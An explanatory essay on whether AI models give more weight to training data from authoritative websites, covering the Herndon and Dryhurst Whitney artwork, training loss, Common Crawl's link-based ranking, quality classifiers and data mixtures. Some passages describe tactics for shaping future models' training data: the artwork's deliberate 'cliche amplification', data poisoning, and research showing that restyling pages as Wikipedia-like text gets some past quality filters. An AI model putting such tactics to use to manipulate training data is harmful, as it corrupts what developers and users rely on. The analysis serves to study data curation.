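# Do AI models give more weight to training data from authoritative websites?

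## The claim and the ways it could be true

Companies train large AI models on text and pictures that automated programs collect from the public web, including museum catalogues, government statistics, abandoned blogs and advertising copy. Some people believe that a model gives more weight to material from an authoritative site, one that people or link-based rankings treat as a trusted source. If they are right, anyone who wanted to influence what future models say or draw would have to consider where a page appears as well as what is on it. In 2024 two artists built a work around this belief.

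### An artwork on a museum's website

Musicians and visual artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst made *xhairymutantx* for the 2024 Whitney Biennial, a large survey show at the Whitney Museum of American Art in New York. The work consists of an image model and a page on the museum's website where anyone can use it to turn a typed description into a picture. Whatever a visitor types, the picture nearly always contains some version of one character, a woman in a puffy green suit whose orange braids can reach the ground. Attempts to make something incendiary produce kittens. The page's running count has reached 60,903 images.

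The character is Herndon as image models already portrayed her. When a user typed her name, public models such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew someone with a few of her features. In an earlier project, *CLASSIFIED* (2021), the artists and their collaborator Jordan Meyer developed a way to extract what these models had learned about her, which was mostly her hair, hardly any of her face, and nothing of her artworks. She had no say in this because the models had learned from pictures that other people had uploaded under her name.

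The artists photographed Herndon in a costume in which hair overruns her body, trained an image model further on the photographs, and opened it to the public. They explain on the Whitney Museum's *xhairymutantx* page that every image carries the caption and tag "Holly Herndon" and sits on "the reputable Whitney.org site", ready for companies to collect as new training data. The caption is essential because image models learn from pictures paired with text, and a picture of a hairy figure without Herndon's name could do little to change what a model associates with her name.

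The artists chose hair because they feared that companies would filter out pictures too far from what models already associated with her. Dataset builders do commonly discard pairs in which caption and picture fit badly. Posting thousands of pictures of a lighthouse captioned with her name would have been closer to the usual idea of data poisoning, which is planting misleading material where AI companies will collect it. The artists also drew on experience from Spawning, an organization they co-founded to give artists some control over AI training. They argue that, for a well-established concept, poisoning may work less well than "cliche amplification", which means finding the feature that a model treats as the essence of a thing and exaggerating it to absurdity. *All together now* (Jebb, 2024) describes the work as a counter-tactic against the reductive tendency of large image models. The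 choice of hair was a guess about which pictures would survive a filter, and it would apply equally on any website, not only a museum's.

### What the museum and the artists claimed

The museum's part in the plan rests on a different premise. The Whitney Museum's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst* (2024) page states outright that "AI programs view institutional websites like whitney.org as trusted sources", and that the artists use its standing to influence AI models. The gallery label in the Whitney Museum's *Whitney Biennial 2024* (2024) shares the premise but says only that the artists "play with the idea" of using that standing. Herndon made the strongest claim in the Whitney Museum's *Minisode* (2024), a short podcast in which she told teenagers that training data is "kind of ranked according to trustworthiness of the source", so anything on whitney.org would rank above a post on a blog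 of hers.

These statements describe three different things. A ranking of data suggests that somebody sorts pages before training starts. In their written statement, the artists describe reputable accounts of history winning out while ChatGPT trains, which would make the preference part of the training process. A program that "views" a site as trusted sounds like a finished model that tends to believe museums. Each of these could be true while the others are false, and neither the museum nor the artists offered evidence for any of them.

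Herndon said at the time that people would have to wait and see what the next models drew. In a later interview, Adobe's *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, she said that the images had flooded the internet and become part of how models represent her, but she described no test of a later model. She also said that models can represent her at all because enough pictures of her exist online to pass a certain threshold, an explanation based on quantity rather than the reputation of the websites.

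### What happens to a page in training

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program sets the weights using the training dataset, which is a collection of documents or captioned pictures. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Large Language Models*, a chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (draft of January 2026), describes how a text model goes through an enormous body of writing, usually cleaned-up parts of the web, and tries to predict the next word at each point. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text already contains the next word. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that people prefer.

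Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Herndon has red hair". Given the first three words, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "hair". The loss is about 0.69 if that probability is one half, and about 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. In a step called a gradient update, the training program then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction.

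One update changes a model's weights very little, but after a great many updates the weights hold regularities. For example, the name "Holly Herndon" makes words about music and red hair more likely, and in an image model it makes orange hair and a blunt fringe more likely to appear. A learned concept is a regularity of this kind. Herndon calls the models' concept of her an "embedding", which strictly means the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or a picture. She says an embedding of a bottle would capture whatever makes something bottle-like.

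The loss is the place to look for a built-in preference for museums, since it determines every update. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the standard version for a text of *T* tokens as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where θ stands for the weights, *x<sub>i</sub>* for the token at position *i*, and *x<sub><i</sub>* for everything before it. This is a plain sum. Every token counts once, and the formula has no term for the author, the web address or the publisher's reputation. If the same text arrives from a museum and from a spam site at the same moment in training, the loss is identical and so is the update.

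In *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, Li, Larson and Leach (2026) multiply each term of the sum by its own weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, which equals 1 for every term in ordinary training. They gave distinctive words more weight than common ones such as "the". When they trained five existing models further with this loss, the stretches of training text that the models repeated word for word became 14% shorter on average. Other methods they survey weight tokens by the model's uncertainty about them or by a second model's usefulness scores. None of these schemes weights tokens by their source. A company could set *w<sub>i</sub>* by web domain with a few lines of code, and it might not announce this. But that would depart from the standard method, so anyone who claims it has happened needs evidence.

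Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still have unequal effects on the model. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no update, so a surprising sentence changes the model more than a familiar one. Each token also serves as context for the tokens that follow. Yuan and colleagues replaced some of the tokens in their training text with wrong but plausible ones. Dropping the wrong tokens from the loss did not reduce the harm, but adding a flag to the input that marked them as unreliable undid about 40% of it. A marker of reliability can therefore change what a model learns even when the loss has no term for reliability, provided the marker is in the model's input. A web address kept only in the developers' records cannot affect learning in this way.

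### More exposures, or more effect from each

The claim could be true in two ways. An exposure is one occasion on which a model trains on a given document or fact. A page on an authoritative site might get more exposures than the same page elsewhere, because crawlers find it more often or because developers are more likely to keep it or repeat it in training. Or each exposure might have more effect, so that training once on a museum's sentence changes the model's later answers more than training once on a blog's. Only this second difference would mean that the model itself gives more weight to the museum, since the number of exposures depends on the people and programs that assembled the dataset.

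A rough piece of bookkeeping keeps these possibilities apart:

$$\text{influence} \approx \begin{pmatrix}\text{chance of}\\ \text{being crawled}\end{pmatrix} \times \begin{pmatrix}\text{chance of passing}\\ \text{the filters}\end{pmatrix} \times \begin{pmatrix}\text{times seen}\\ \text{in training}\end{pmatrix} \times \begin{pmatrix}\text{effect per}\\ \text{exposure}\end{pmatrix}$$

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages, and filters are the rules and scoring programs developers use to discard much of what crawlers collect. Nobody has shown by measurement that this formula holds as a law. It is useful because anyone who claims that "models trust museums" has to specify which factor they mean.

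The last two factors do have a formal precedent. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the influence of a training example *z* on a test question *z′* by adding up how much the loss on the question falls each time the training program uses the example:

$$\text{influence}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\,\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\,\big]$$

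Here *w<sub>t</sub>* are the weights before step *t*, and ℓ is the loss. The sum has one term for every exposure, so it equals the number of exposures times the average effect per exposure. When the steps are small, each term is roughly the step size multiplied by a measure of agreement between the weight change that the training example calls for and the one that would help with the test question. A page about Herndon's hair therefore influences answers to questions about Herndon's hair but has very little influence on answers to questions about bread. The publisher enters the calculation only if its name is part of the example. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the same sum to diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

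Treating the effect per exposure as a fixed property of a page is only an approximation. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this effect directly in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued pretraining unfinished versions of OLMo, a language model with public training data, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. First exposures had more effect than later ones, and a model with 7 billion weights gained more from an exposure than one with 1 billion.

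How strong a trace a text leaves in a model also depends on how often it appears relative to the rest of the training data, and on when it appears. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on text into which they had inserted passages between 0 and 256 times, choosing the number for each passage at random. Passages inserted equally often left a stronger trace in a model trained on 100 billion tokens than in one trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training.

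Still, the number of exposures explains a good deal on its own. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in OLMo's training data that mention both halves of each fact, for example France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model answered correctly. On this scale, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so later mentions add much less. Famous facts may be easier to learn for reasons besides repetition, but Wei and colleagues ruled this out for their passages by inserting them at random, and they also found that repetition strengthens memory. Through repetition alone, a website could therefore have a large influence on a model that gives no extra weight to any publisher.

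An example with invented numbers shows how large. A museum and a blogger publish the same paragraph about a painter.

| | Chance of being crawled | Chance of passing the filters | Times seen | Effect per exposure | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum page | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Blog page | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

The museum's paragraph has thirty times the influence, although every exposure has the same effect on the model. In a second invented case, the blog page is as likely as the museum page to be crawled and pass the filters, and it is repeated as often, but the model discounts blogs, so each exposure to the blog has one thirtieth of the effect. The blog's influence is again 0.06. Someone who saw only the two totals could not tell the cases apart, but they call for different responses. If selection and repetition explain the gap, a blogger can close most of it by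 getting the paragraph past the filters, and a developer worried about manipulated museum pages can limit how often they appear in training. If the model discounts blogs, getting past the filters helps the blogger much less, and limiting repetition doesn't change the extra weight the model gives to each exposure to a museum page.

The same ambiguity applies to *xhairymutantx*. If a chatbot next year draws Herndon with braids down to the floor, it may have fetched the museum's page when the user asked, a technique known as retrieval. Retrieval adds pages to the model's input without changing its weights. A preference for trusted sites at that stage would come from the search tool or from how the model processes its input, so it wouldn't show how much the page counted in training.

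Even if a model produced the braids with retrieval switched off, that would not show that the museum's name had mattered. More than sixty thousand captioned pictures might have been enough on any website to influence how models depict someone who told Adobe that they know her as a "redheaded generic blob". The artists also designed the pictures to agree with what the models had already learned, and photographs of the costume appear on other sites, including Adobe's. To isolate the museum's contribution, the artists would have needed to put a similar set of pictures of a similarly known person on an ordinary website, then compare what later models produced for each person. The project did not include this comparison.

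## How crawlers and quality filters choose which pages get in

A page can influence a model during training only if a crawler downloads it and it then passes the filters. Common Crawl, the public archive behind many training datasets, uses links between sites to decide what to download, so it is more likely to include pages from sites that many others link to. The filters that developers apply afterwards mostly use only the page's text, not the site's reputation.

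### How Common Crawl ranks websites

Common Crawl is a nonprofit organization that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Few developers could collect this much themselves. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) examined 47 text models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on filtered versions of the archive. More than 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. The developers of some later models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, disclosed nothing about their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot tell how much those models depended on the archive.

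Two billion pages are still a small part of the web, and a crawler that follows every link it finds soon ends up in spam, including networks of junk pages that can trap it. Until 2016, Common Crawl relied heavily on lists of addresses donated by other organizations. When the donations dwindled, it began to rank sites by their links. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) describes a map of the links between 385 million hosts, which are site addresses such as en.wikipedia.org. The crawler had recently visited only 17% of these hosts, and Common Crawl knew of the rest only from links, so it needed a way to decide which to visit next. Its map from the June to August 2026 crawls has 235 million hosts and 3.1 billion links.

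The main score that Common Crawl calculates from this map is harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it for a site *x* as

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where *d(y, x)* is the smallest number of links that would take a reader from site *y* to site *x*. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to *x* adds 0. An older measure, closeness, divides 1 by the sum of all the distances. That fails on the web, where many sites have no route to each other, because a single infinite distance brings the whole score down to zero.

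Suppose the web consisted of a museum, a newspaper, a university, a blog and a shop. The newspaper and the university link to the museum, the blog links to the newspaper, and the shop links to the blog.

| Starting from | Links to reach the museum | Adds to the museum's score | Links to reach the blog | Adds to the blog's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1 | 1 | no route | 0 |
| University | 1 | 1 | no route | 0 |
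| Blog | 2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| Shop | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Museum | – | – | no route | 0 |
| **Harmonic centrality** | | **2.83** | | **1** |

If the museum then linked to the blog, the newspaper and the university could reach the blog in two steps, and the blog's score would rise from 1 to 3. On the real web, a link from a site that a million others link to could add about half a million to the target's score, provided those sites had no shorter route to it. A spammer who sets up a thousand throwaway sites that link to one target adds only about a thousand.

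Common Crawl also publishes PageRank, the score that Google's founders devised for their search engine. Each site divides its own score among the sites it links to, so a link from an important site is worth more than one from an obscure site. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page, spammers can inflate PageRank with large networks of sites that link to each other, and harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate.

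The same page gives the formula for harmonic centrality the other way round, with distances running outward from a site. This is probably a mistake, because the page cites Boldi and Vigna's definition, which measures distances toward a site, and Baack, who interviewed Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, also describes a score that rises when other sites link to a domain. The direction matters because any site could raise an outward score by publishing more links, even if no one else linked to it.

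According to Baack, Common Crawl chooses pages from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Each page starts with its site's centrality score, then gains or loses points depending on when the crawler last fetched it, so that new and neglected pages have a chance of being included. The crawler takes the highest-scoring pages until it reaches a fixed total. A site's centrality also determines how many of its pages a single crawl may include. Wikipedia scores high enough to appear in every crawl, though never in full, while a lower-scoring site may appear in one crawl and be missing from the next.

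In a January 2026 blog post for search marketers (Common Crawl, 2026), Stephen Burns argues that the crawler visits sites with high harmonic centrality more often, that these sites therefore appear in more of the monthly archives, and that they consequently make up more of the training data. The first two steps fit Baack's description of the crawler. The third depends on how developers use the archives, including whether they remove pages repeated across them. Burns doesn't estimate how much a higher score improves a page's chances of inclusion.

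Burns also notes that the top-ranked domains, such as Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia, are among the ones AI models cite most often. He suggests that the main reason is probably genuine authority. He treats success in live search as a confirmed factor and heavy representation in training data as a possible one. Facebook does not fit the training-data explanation well, since Baack lists it among the sites that block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages. In a guide for site owners, Burns goes further and says that a site missing from the crawl is missing from the model. That is too strong, because developers combine Common Crawl with other datasets, and a claim can also reach a model through other sites that repeat it.

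### Whether well-linked sites make better training data

Common Crawl's staff treat links as a rough guide to quality. The organization's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would be worse because it would include more low-ranked pages, and so more junk. If well-linked pages did make better training data, developers would have a reason to favour them at every later step too.

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) argue in *CRAW4LLM* that links are a poor guide to which pages to crawl for training data. They simulated several crawlers on a commercial search engine's collection of 900 million English pages, with each crawler gathering 20 million. One prioritized the pages with the most incoming links, and another chose pages at random. A third first followed links from the pages rated highest by a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that developers can leave out the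 low-scoring ones. They then trained a language model with 411 million weights on each set of pages and tested it on 23 tasks. For comparison, they trained another model on pages from the top tenth of the entire collection, as ranked by the classifier.

The model trained on the third crawler's pages reached 95.3% of the comparison model's score. The model trained on randomly crawled pages reached 78.1%, and the one trained on pages chosen by links reached only 69.5%. By extrapolation, the link-based crawler would have had to collect almost five times as many pages to match the classifier-based one. The simulation counted links to individual pages, but Common Crawl starts from the centrality of whole sites.

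Ostendorff (2026) tested Common Crawl's method more closely in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from within the Common Crawl Foundation. Ostendorff scored about three million documents from an early 2024 crawl with ten classifiers, then simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. When it visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as it did in random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given a list of the hosts with the best pages would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as random order. Centrality is therefore better than random order under most definitions of quality, but not by much. Ostendorff trained no language models, so the results show only how well links predict classifier scores.

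Ostendorff attributes part of the weak relationship to language. The classifier from DCLM, a widely used open dataset, scores non-English sites far higher than English ones, and centrality also varies by language. The correlation between centrality and DCLM scores is −0.08 across all sites but 0.06 among English sites. Language cannot explain the poor result for link-based crawling in Yu and colleagues' simulation, though, because all of their pages were in English.

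For 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff also compared the share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had downloaded with the share of those downloads that passed a quality filter. The correlation was close to zero (−0.08), though most hosts were already almost fully crawled, which left little room for a strong relationship. But Ostendorff estimates that this one crawl left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew, assuming that a host's missing pages resemble those the crawler fetched.

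Many of the missing pages belonged to sites that people would ordinarily call authoritative, so a respected institution can evidently have much of its site left out of the archive. Ostendorff could sort only about a fifth of the neglected hosts by type, and among those, news outlets and scholarly repositories were the most common. Sites with British addresses accounted for 23% of the missing pages but only 6% of hosts. Encyclopedias and dictionaries were hardly affected, because the crawler already covered the big ones well.

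Links could still help a developer choose among pages that have already been crawled. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained models with 1.4 billion weights on sets of pages selected by their hosts' position in the web. Choosing pages from the hosts that scored highest on a close relative of PageRank gave an average accuracy of 39.6% on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8% for random selection. The best mixture by position alone reached 41.4%. It drew half its pages from the most central hosts and half from the most peripheral, with centrality measured by how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others.

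Pages from peripheral hosts were especially useful for factual knowledge. Models trained only on these pages scored about 35.4% on science and factual questions, compared with 34.2% for random selection and about 34% for central hosts. These differences are small and come from small models, so they may not hold in larger commercial systems. Even so, they give developers no reason to favour a site merely because many others link to it. Selecting pages with a text classifier raised average accuracy more, to 42.3%, and combining the classifier with the half-and-half mixture raised it to 43.8%.

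### How a quality classifier works

According to Yu and colleagues, developers often discard more than 90% of the pages that crawlers collect. Some filters are simple rules that may remove pages in the wrong language, lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, or pages that contain words from a list of obscenities. Google's C4, a dataset made from Common Crawl in 2019, used only rules like these. Many later datasets also use a quality classifier, the step where a museum's reputation might seem most likely to matter.

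*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a reference set, a fairly small collection of documents that they consider good, and take an equal number of documents from an ordinary web crawl. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its wording and subject. A simple statistical model then learns to tell from these numbers which collection a document came from. The developers run this model over the whole crawl, giving every document a score between 0 and 1, and keep, for example, the highest-scoring tenth.

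If the classifier worked perfectly, the score of a document *x* would be

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where *p<sub>ref</sub>(x)* is the probability of drawing such a document from the reference set, and *p<sub>web</sub>(x)* the probability of drawing it from the crawl. A document three times as likely to come from the reference set as from the crawl would score 0.75. The formula has no term for the site that published the document.

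Authoritative sites shaped many of the early reference sets. For Meta's first LLaMA model, Touvron and colleagues (2023) filtered Common Crawl with a classifier whose examples of good text were pages that Wikipedia cites as references. Google used Wikipedia and books as the reference set for PaLM. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, lists a classifier for the RedPajama dataset that separated Wikipedia-like text from everything else. For The Pile (2020), the research group EleutherAI instead used pages that people had posted on Reddit and that had received at least three upvotes.

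These choices brought human judgments about sources into the filter only indirectly. The classifiers were trained on Wikipedia articles, the pages those articles cite and popular Reddit links as examples of good text, and every other page had to resemble those examples to get in. A page was no more likely to get in because another page on the same site had been cited by Wikipedia or upvoted on Reddit.

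More recent reference sets rely less on trusted publishers. The DCLM classifier learned from answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and from example conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4. FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, used grades instead of a reference set. Its developers had a large language model, Llama 3, grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades, because running Llama 3 on billions of pages would cost too much. A common rule is to keep pages that score at least 3.

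As Ostendorff points out, all of these classifiers take only the text as input, not the domain or the links to the page. They give identical documents the same score, whether a museum or a blogger publishes them. In the previous section's invented example, the museum's paragraph had a better chance of passing the filters than the blogger's copy. With a text classifier, that difference could come only from the other text on the page, which the classifier scores along with the paragraph.

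Some sites' pages score much higher than others'. In Ostendorff's sample, differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores. The average quality of three pages from a host correlated at 0.53 with the quality of its other pages. This is consistent with some sites employing editors and others publishing lists of products. A filter can therefore keep most of one site and discard most of another without any information about who runs them.

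Well-linked sites have a slight advantage with some quality filters because of the text on their pages. Across twelve classifiers, the correlation between a host's harmonic centrality, a measure of how well linked it is, and its typical score ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. Among English sites alone, it reached 0.24 for a fast imitation of FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

### What rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can do

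If a classifier sees only text, changing how a page is written might get it through. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 web pages chosen at random from the FineWeb dataset. They instructed a language model, Qwen 2.5, to rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

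| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column shows the share of rewritten pages that reached the usual threshold of 3 even though the originals scored 2 or less. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives about 7% and its main text gives 6%. The 6% figure is probably right, because the main text is more specific and attributes the figure of more than 7% to the Mixtral classifier. With a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages.

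Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted pages into 26 subject areas, with 20,000 examples from each. In every area, the rewritten versions scored higher on average than the originals. Scores differed by subject before rewriting, with science pages among the highest, so a threshold of 3 or 4 overrepresents some subjects.

Part of the increase may be deserved, because a language model could make a cluttered page more useful for learning by turning it into orderly paragraphs. But automatic rewriting can also introduce errors or alter the content. To see whether the scores matched human judgment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 documents by the same criteria that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given Llama 3 for the original grading. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those from Llama 3.1, a closely related model.

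This suggests that much of the problem lies in the grades themselves, which the small classifier learns to copy. However, the researchers drew the 100 documents from cases where rewriting had changed the classifier's score the most, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

Changing a page's style can therefore help it somewhat to reach a training dataset, even if the page has no connection to a respected institution. But the average rewritten page scored about 1.5, far below the threshold, and over 90% of the low-scoring pages still failed after rewriting.

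### What filtering improves

Nait Saada and colleagues found that these filters do not quite select whatever most resembles a trusted source. They trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections from a large web dataset, using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on a test of school science questions. If that improvement came from selecting text similar to the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference set. Instead, they often became worse at it once filtering passed a certain strictness, and with two of the reference sets, strict filtering left them worse at it than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

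The formula for the score helps explain this. A document scores higher the more likely it would be in the reference set and the less likely it would be in the ordinary crawl. A document that closely resembles the reference set can therefore still get a low score, because the web is full of similar documents. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text rather than by imitating good text. Their 2026 version of the paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that training on filtered web pages can give better results than training on the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on alone.

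A reference set of trusted pages therefore doesn't guarantee that the filter will pick trustworthy pages, or even pages similar to those in the set. Classifiers can also learn irrelevant features. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one that tended to give shorter texts higher scores. None of the tests in these studies measured whether the selected pages were more accurate than the discarded ones, though accuracy is what readers would normally mean by trustworthiness.

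### Whose writing passes as high quality

A filter that ignores web addresses can still favour writers of higher social status, because people's backgrounds affect how they write. Gururangan and colleagues studied this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), when Wikipedia and Reddit links were the usual reference sets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, tended to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Baack adds that most Reddit users were white and male, so their upvotes were a questionable standard for everyone else's writing. Simple rules have similar problems. The list of forbidden words used to filter C4 also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities.

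Newer classifiers are also biased, but not all in the same direction. In Ostendorff's sample, the DCLM classifier gave the typical English site a score of 0.0005 and the typical site in another language 0.29. Nvidia's Nemotron quality classifier did the reverse, with 0.49 for English sites and 0.37 for the others. Both learned mainly from English text, so their scores for other languages may mean very little. Many developers remove those languages before scoring pages, which limits the problem in English datasets but not in multilingual datasets filtered with the same tools.

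Across 462,494 documents, the scores from these two classifiers had a correlation of −0.46. Some of this disagreement probably comes from their opposite treatment of languages. Still, one developer may keep a document that another throws away. The chance of passing the filters, which the bookkeeping formula treats as a single number, therefore depends on which developer's filter is used, and adapting a page to one classifier might make it less acceptable to another.

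### Lists of blocked addresses

Developers sometimes judge a page by its address, usually to exclude it. For RefinedWeb, a dataset released in 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute used a University of Toulouse list of 4.6 million addresses, which is mainly meant for regulating internet use in schools. It also scored each address based on suspicious words in it. According to Baack, the developers wanted only to remove adult content, and they hoped that filtering by address would harm minority groups less than classifiers or simple word lists do. They did not examine the biases in the university's list.

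The blocklist excludes every page on a listed site, however good the text is, so a mistaken entry can remove a whole site. It treats all other sites equally. Unless one of them had been blocked by mistake, the Whitney Museum's website and a personal blog by Holly Herndon would both pass this step, and neither would gain an advantage.

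## How often a model sees each source

A page that passes the filters may appear in training many times, once or not at all. This depends partly on the mixture, which is the share of training that developers assign to each source. The most direct way to favour an authoritative source is to upsample it, which means showing it to the model more often than its size alone would warrant.

### Extra passes over Wikipedia

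OpenAI upsampled Wikipedia when it trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. The company's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives this mixture, in which a pass is one complete run through a source:

| Source | Passes | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
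| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

The passes should follow from the other two columns:

$$\text{passes} = \frac{\text{share of training} \times 300 \text{ billion}}{\text{tokens available}}$$

For Common Crawl this gives 180/410, or 0.44. For Wikipedia it gives 3.0, and rounding in the share and the size can explain the difference from the reported 3.4. For WebText2 it gives about 3.5, which is too far from the reported 2.9 for rounding to explain, so one of the WebText2 figures is probably wrong.

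By the published figures, GPT-3 trained on the average Wikipedia sentence 7.7 times as often as on the average sentence from the filtered crawl (3.4 passes versus 0.44). More than half of the crawl was never used in training. OpenAI deliberately sampled more often from the datasets it considered better, and accepted that the model might fit the repeated text a little too closely.

Common Crawl made up 82% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3 but only 60% of those it trained the model on. Baack's figure of more than 80% therefore seems to refer to the tokens collected.

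The extra passes went to particular datasets, not to respected sites in general. A museum's page in the filtered crawl was sampled at the same rate as a blogger's. WebText2 gave an advantage to some ordinary web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, regardless of who published them.

Other developers of the period treated Wikipedia similarly. Microsoft and Nvidia made 3.2 passes over it, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). Meta made 2.45 passes over it in *LLaMA* (2023), while using most of its other data only once. Google set the mixture in *GLaM* (2021) partly to keep small sources such as Wikipedia from appearing too often. Even so, Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens made up 6% of the mixture, while 143 billion tokens of filtered web pages made up 42%, so each Wikipedia token appeared about seven times as often as a token from the web pages.

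### What Olmo 3 repeats

Newer models do not necessarily favour Wikipedia this way. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can make the same calculation for a recent model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the tokens available and the tokens used in pretraining. Dividing the second by the first gives the average number of passes.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average passes |
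|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia pages 7.7 times as often as on the average crawled page, and that ratio has since fallen to about 1.2. The sources repeated in Olmo 3's training are code and mathematics.

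This follows from how the developers chose the mixture. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. They used the results to estimate which mixture would do best without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. The procedure favors sources that improve test results, regardless of the publisher's reputation, and the tests include a lot of mathematics and programming.

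How often a page appeared also varied widely around the Common Crawl average. The developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, then used a quality classifier to divide each topic into 20 levels. They discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A web page at the top of its topic could therefore appear about ten times as often as the average Wikipedia article. The classifier scores only text, so this kind of upsampling can favour a well-written blog over a dull ministry page. Topic also affected how often a page appeared, because science, technology and software made up a much larger share of the final mixture than of the web.

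### Sources saved for the end of training

Developers now often follow the main part of pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, that uses more carefully selected data. Ettinger and colleagues argue that a valuable source may be too small to make a difference among six trillion tokens, and that developers should save it for midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3.

The pretraining table understates Wikipedia's role. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a midtraining mixture of 300 billion tokens for the previous model, OLMo 2, that repeated Wikipedia data four times. Olmo 3's midtraining data contains no ordinary Wikipedia articles, but it includes 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another language model wrote from Wikipedia passages, which is more text than Wikipedia itself contributed to pretraining.

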